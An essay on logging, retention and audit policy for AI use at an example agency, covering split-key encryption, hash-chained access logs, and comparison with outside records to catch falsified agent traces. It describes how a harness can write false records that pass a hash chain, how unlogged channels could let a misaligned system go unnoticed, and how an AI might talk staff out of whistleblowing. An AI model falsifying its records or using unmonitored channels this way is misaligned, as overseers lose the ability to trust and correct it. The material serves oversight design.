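The proposal treats ordinary users differently from staff. It would allow most commercial use without storing any content, provided the model was less capable than the most advanced ones. This distinction makes sense even if one rejects the rest of the plan, because so few users are in a position to corrupt a model.

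Publishing the logs immediately would be harsher on researchers than the Federal Reserve's release of meeting transcripts after five years, which still made newcomers more guarded. A young researcher whose prompts could be public the same day would have good reason to take a half-formed idea to a colleague's office instead, but she would still need the data centre's computers for her experiments. Publication would probably reveal most of what researchers did but much less of what they were thinking. Publishing the code, the training changes and the agents' actions could provide much of the benefit, while auditors kept the prompts and opened them when they needed to explain a particular piece of code, change or action.

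## Setting retention, access and safeguards: a worked minimal policy

An AI company can keep its researchers' prompts sealed until an auditor has a reason to open them, and the example agency can treat its officials' conversations the same way. The agency's policy must specify how long the sealed record is kept, who can open it, and which conversations it excludes. Every figure about the agency is illustrative, including the 200 conversations a month about settling appeals. The assumption that half of all problems come to light within four months, which matters most for retention, is also illustrative.

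### How long to keep a conversation

A conversation helps an investigator only if the agency still has it when somebody notices the problem. Suppose an unnoticed problem has the same chance of coming to light every month. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of problems that surface while the record still exists is

*C* = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*)

where *t* is the retention period and *m* is the median delay. With a median of four months, keeping conversations for 30 days covers about 16% of problems, six months about 65%, and two years about 98%. The answer changes a great deal with the median.

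| Retention period | Median delay 14 days | 4 months | 12 months | 23 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 77% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| 6 months | Over 99% | 65% | 29% | 17% |
| 1 year | Over 99% | 88% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 years | Over 99% | 98% | 75% | 51% |

Nobody has measured how long it takes to notice that an AI system is giving slanted advice, so the medians here are for computer intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers, the median was 122 days, or about four months. Slanted advice is probably closer to espionage than to ransomware, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand money.

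Workplace fraud takes longer to find. ACFE, an association of fraud examiners, studied 2,402 cases for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) and found that the median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. The median was 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 months for frauds by owners and executives.

The fraud figures also provide a check on the exponential curve. For a 12-month median, the curve predicts that 29% of cases are found within six months, 75% within two years and 3% after more than five years. ACFE found 33%, roughly three quarters and 5%, so the curve fits well but somewhat underestimates the share of very slow cases. Both studies count only the problems that somebody eventually found, so the true delays are longer.

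The percentages apply to problems that happen once. If the agency's AI agent misreads a deadline every week for a year, even a 30-day log will contain recent examples when somebody complains, but the earliest ones will have been deleted. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days, which left organisations with 90-day logs unable to find out how the intruders had got in.

The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *m*, so halving the delay helps as much as doubling the retention period. In the fraud study, cases detected through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those the police reported to the organisation. A monthly tally of the AI system's recommendations could similarly shorten the delay without requiring the agency to keep more of what officials type.

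Content and metadata can have different periods because they do different jobs. After a year, metadata can still identify the other people a faulty batch affected, and it reveals much less about the official. The text loses value faster, since replay stops working once the vendor retires the model. The agency might choose these periods:

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content, reasoning traces and what tools returned | 6 months | Covers about 65% of one-off problems |
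| Summaries and risk scores | 6 months | A score should not outlast the text needed to check it |
| Metadata, including which documents the AI opened | 2 years | Finds affected people after the text has gone |
| Tally of recommendations | 5 years | Compares model versions and contains nothing that staff typed |
| History of the system's settings | Life of the system plus 2 years | Dates each change |
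| Record of who opened which conversation | 2 years | Lets staff complain about snooping after the text has gone |

With a median delay of four months, the agency would have the full conversation for about 65% of one-off problems, only metadata for another third, and nothing for under 2%. Keeping content for six months also matches the EU's legal minimum for logs of high-risk systems. If the agency deleted content after 30 days, it would need to keep a random sample for longer. It doesn't need a sample if it keeps everything for six months, but it then can't use older text to investigate new questions.

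If experience showed that problems usually surface within two weeks, the agency should cut the content period to 30 days. If the median time to surface were a year, only 29% of problems would surface before a six-month period ended. Keeping everyone's conversations for two years would raise that share to 75%, but it would quadruple the store from 600,000 conversations to 2.4 million, so it would be better to find problems sooner.

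### What pilots accept from a cockpit voice recorder

Airliners carry a record at least as intrusive as an AI log, but keep it for a much shorter time. A cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversations and other cockpit sounds. For years, US rules required only two hours of recording, after which new sound replaces the oldest.

The federal regulations on eCFR require the operator to keep the recording for at least 60 days after a serious accident or incident that ends the flight. They also bar the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using it to fine pilots or act against their licences.

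A crash usually cuts the recorder's power, which preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the recorder keeps running and can overwrite the event. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over other aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the approach. The NTSB, which investigates US accidents, counted 14 other investigations since 2018 in which recordings were lost, including those into seven serious runway incursions in 2023 and the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in January 2024.

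The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, with later deadlines for some smaller ones. Congress had already ordered airlines to refit their existing fleets by 2030. For a new aircraft, the longer recorder costs at most about $5,200 more.

Of the 114 comments on the proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. Pilots worried that recordings would leak, that employers or prosecutors would use them, and that 25 hours of audio would include earlier flights unrelated to any accident. According to AVBrief's *Final Rule Issued For 25-Hour CVRs*, some pilot groups argued that the rule "turns a safety tool into a surveillance tool". The Teamsters union and four individuals warned that crews would censor themselves. Pilots catch each other's mistakes by speaking up, so self-censorship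 could cause accidents.

The FAA answered the fear of misuse better than the fear about candour. It pointed to the existing ban on using recordings to punish pilots and said nobody had reported the agency misusing one. But it also said it could not control what an airline does with a recording after the FAA returns the device. ALPA (2024), the largest pilots' union, says the 2024 Act also protects pilots from discipline by their employers, though the FAA would not enforce that protection. The union also helped defeat a proposal for video cameras in the cockpit.

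Neither side measured whether pilots speak less freely when the cockpit recorder keeps more audio. Researchers could probably find out, because Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021.

Even a longer recording can be lost if nobody stops the recorder in time. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*, reported that in July 2026 the FAA told airlines to cut power to the cockpit voice recorder as soon as a reportable incident is over. Similarly, any official or complaints handler at the example agency should be able to suspend deletion of a conversation at once, without gaining any right to read it.

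However, the agency can't overwrite its logs as quickly as a cockpit recorder does. Someone in the cockpit will notice most flight incidents within minutes, but an official who receives slanted advice may never realize it.

### Who may read the log

Under the agency's policy, software scans every conversation as it arrives, adds a line to the tally and checks for serious faults. Another model rechecks whatever the software flags. If the recheck keeps false alarms to 0.1%, about 170 flags a month would reach a person.

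Reviewers would also open 130 conversations drawn at random, without knowing which ones the software had flagged, so having a conversation opened would not be an accusation. The random sample would also give the agency some check on what the software misses, although a fault that occurs once in 1,300 conversations would turn up there only about once every ten months. Reading all 300 conversations at five minutes each would take 25 hours a month. The average official would have a conversation opened about every seven months.

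Internal audit and the data protection office would both have to approve opening any logged conversation, and would record the reason. They could approve the 300 conversations opened each month as one batch, but a search for a named person's conversations would need its own approval, and the agency would tell that person afterwards unless doing so would wreck an investigation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, favours batch approval for the actions of AI agents, because people who approve items one at a time may start to approve them without checking.

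Two approvals give less protection than they appear to if both offices report to the same director, who can pressure both. The agency could reduce this risk by having one office report to an outside board.

Each time someone opens a log, the software should also record their name, the time and the reason. That record can expose snooping afterwards, but it can't stop a reviewer from photographing the screen or repeating what they read. It deters snooping only if somebody checks it, so an elected staff representative should get a monthly summary.

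Restricting access also makes faults harder to fix. In 2025 three overlapping bugs degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic said that its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs, except where users had sent feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). The agency should likewise let an official release her own conversation to the technical team with one click.

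### Locking the log with a split key

An administrator who controls the storage can open the files without approval unless they are encrypted. The logging system would hold a public key, which can encrypt a conversation but not decrypt it. Decrypting it takes the matching private key, which the agency would split among internal audit, the data protection office and the staff representative so that any two can rebuild it.

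Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the private key is the number 7. The agency picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives internal audit the point (1, 10), the data protection office (2, 13) and the staff representative (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, the key. One point isn't enough to find the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers, and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

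The agency should generate a new key pair every month. March's private key would then decrypt only March's conversations, and destroying every copy of that key would make those conversations unreadable, even in forgotten backups.

A split key protects only text the agency has already encrypted. The scanning software has to read each conversation first, so whoever controls the machine it runs on could copy the text. After an authorised opening, the readers also have the text, and the computer that rebuilt the key has to erase the key. Two holders can collude, or a judge can order them to cooperate. If two holders lose their shares, a month of evidence becomes unreadable, so the holders should practise opening a dummy file every few months.

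### Making changes visible with a hash chain

Someone who can't read the log may still want to alter it, particularly the list of who opened what. The agency can make alterations visible by linking the entries in a chain of hashes, short codes that change whenever the text behind them changes. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording AI agents, traces the method back to Haber and Stornetta's linked time stamps. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, later applied a related method across the internet.

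*aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what AI agents may do, hashes each log entry together with its sequence number and the previous hash. A toy version shows why this works. It starts from 1 and, for each entry, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of the conversation that somebody opened, and keeps the last three digits as the new hash.

| Entry | What happened | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
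| 1 | A reviewer opened conversation 412 | 7 × 1 + 412 = 419 | 419 |
| 2 | A reviewer opened conversation 87 | 7 × 419 + 87 = 3,020 | 020 |
| 3 | A reviewer opened conversation 655 | 7 × 20 + 655 = 795 | 795 |

If the reviewer changes 87 to 88 to hide what he read, the hash of entry 2 becomes 021 and the hash of entry 3 becomes 802, and neither matches its stored value. Anyone could get around this toy rule with a little arithmetic, but with a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that has the same hash.

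Someone who controls the whole log could still change entry 2 and recalculate every hash from there on, and the new chain would pass its own check. To catch this, the agency has to send the latest hash to somebody outside, who would still have the original value, 795, on file.

The deletion of a log's newest entries is also easy to miss. *CATP* (2026), another authorisation and audit system for agents, tested a 600-entry log, storing outside copies of its hash after entries 200 and 400. When cut to 350 entries, the log passed its own check but failed against the copy made at 400. When cut to 550, it passed both. If the agency sends out a hash every evening, a cheat can remove only that day's entries without being detected.

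Deleting anything the chain covers would break it, so *aiAuthZ* has the chain cover a hash of the content instead of the encrypted content. The agency can then erase a conversation's text after six months and keep the metadata, and the chain still verifies. The agency should mix a random number into each content hash and erase that number along with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and check whether it matches.

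### Comparing the log with a record somebody else keeps

A tamper-evident log cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such a log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this is for AI agents. An agent runs inside a "harness", the code that calls its tools and writes its record. They added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 where the harness left out the model's reply and 14 where it added a sentence the model never produced.

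Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records with missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection.

Careful reading often misses alterations to a record. One of the AI examiners noticed 49% of the records that Dai and colleagues had altered and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Comparing each record with a separate one made outside the harness found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were in software, and the outside record covered everything passing between the harness and the model. An agency that buys its AI system may not be able to capture all of that.

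The agency can get part of the benefit from systems it already has. The document store can list what the agent opened, and the mail system can list the letters it sent. Each month, an auditor would compare these lists with the agent's log and look for entries missing from either side. If the log had omitted the 12 wrongful rejection letters, the mail system would still list them. The lists contain no prompts, so they add little that staff might fear.

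The same method lets staff check the agency's promises. "Nobody reads your conversations without two approvals" is too vague to test. Zhao recommends specifying the exact rule, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed to check it, who writes each record, and how to reach a verdict. To check March, for example, an auditor could compare the key holders' list of approvals with the storage provider's own list of files opened. If the approvals list is complete, a single opening without a listed approval proves that the agency broke its promise. Proving that the agency kept its promise requires the provider's list to be complete too. If the provider lost a day's records and the auditor found no breach elsewhere, the verdict should be "undecidable". Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm and has not tested it on a real one.

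### Conversations the agency leaves out

Three kinds of conversation need their own channels: legal advice, occupational health and whistleblowing. Each channel gives a misaligned system somewhere to go unnoticed.

In the legal channel, the monthly totals would show overseers whether the system usually advises lawyers to settle, but not whether it ever mentions a particular defence. Auditors can partly make up for this by asking the system invented legal questions and having an outside lawyer read the answers.

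In the health channel, staff ask about stress, medication or returning to work after an illness. The agency would store no content and strip names from the metadata. This may be the most serious gap in oversight for individuals, since Sharma and colleagues found the potential for distorted judgement highest in personal matters. Occupational health staff should test the system with invented patients, and each user should be able to save a private copy in case something goes wrong.

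The agency should not log even metadata for whistleblowing, because a line showing that an official opened the channel at 14:12, two days before a complaint arrived, could identify her. It should require no login and publish only a quarterly count. Protecting this channel justifies losing a good deal of evidence, because ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied more than half of the tips.

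Such a channel would hold no record of an AI system talking people out of reporting, or of an official using the system to rewrite stolen case files. Auditors can test for the first problem by submitting invented concerns every month and checking whether the answers explain where to report them. The agency should give the health and whistleblowing channels no access to its document store, both to limit the second problem and to discourage people from moving ordinary casework there.

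### Four policies compared

The table compares the sealed log with three alternatives. It assumes that, in every case, the median delay is four months and the agency keeps metadata for two years. The agency also keeps the 5% sample and the open log for two years, and software analyses only stored conversations.

| Policy | What it can detect | Text it could expose | Legitimate use it may deter |
|---|---|---|---|
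| Metadata only | Which accounts and model versions a fault involved, but not the advice | None | Probably little, if managers get no charts of who uses AI |
| Metadata plus a 5% content sample | The conversation behind about 5% of one-off incidents; a tilt from 50% to 60% in about 20 months | 120,000 conversations | Unknown; the log keeps two or three of an average official's 50 a month |
| All content sealed for six months | The conversation behind about 65% of incidents; a tilt from 50% to 55% in four months | 600,000 conversations, behind two approvals | Unknown; depends on whether staff trust the seal |
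| Everything open to managers | The conversation behind up to 98% of incidents, if staff keep using the system | 2.4 million conversations, to any manager | Probably the most, especially for sensitive questions |

On these assumptions, the sealed log seems best, followed by the sample, then metadata alone, then the open log. The open log would cover more incidents than the sealed one if no conversations moved elsewhere, but it loses that advantage if about a third of the relevant ones move to personal phones, leaving those that officials don't mind their managers reading.

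The choice between the sealed log and the sample is closer, and it depends on how much more use the sealed log deters. Suppose the agency has 20 incidents a year that it can't explain without the conversation. The sealed log would contain the conversation for about 13 of them and the sample for about one, a difference of 12. If sealing everything deterred 1% more conversations than sampling did, the agency would lose 12,000 conversations a year, or 1,000 for each extra incident explained. At ten minutes of saved work per conversation, that is about 167 hours of staff time per incident, which may be worth losing when the incident is a batch of wrongly rejected appeals.

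If sealing deterred 10% more, the loss would be about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year, and the sample would be the better policy for most agencies. A longer delay before anyone notices an incident would also favor the sample. If the median delay were 12 months, the sealed log would explain only about five more incidents than the sample, so the hours lost for each would more than double. The difference in deterrence could also be close to zero, since an official who knows that the agency stores one conversation in 20, but not which one, may be just as guarded as if it stored them all.

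An agency that cares more about detecting a tilt than explaining single incidents can keep much less text. Software could add each conversation to the tally as it arrives, then discard all but the 5% sample. This would detect a shift from 50% to 55% as quickly as the sealed log, while holding a fifth as many conversations. The agency would have to sample appeals more heavily, because a plain 5% sample would include only ten conversations a month about settling, too few to check the software's counting.

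The agency could apply the sample to half its staff and the sealed log to the other half, then compare the two groups' use. Even with all 2,000 people taking part, the trial could rule out only a very large difference in deterrence. It couldn't distinguish a 1% loss in use, at which the sealed log is the better choice, from a loss several times larger.
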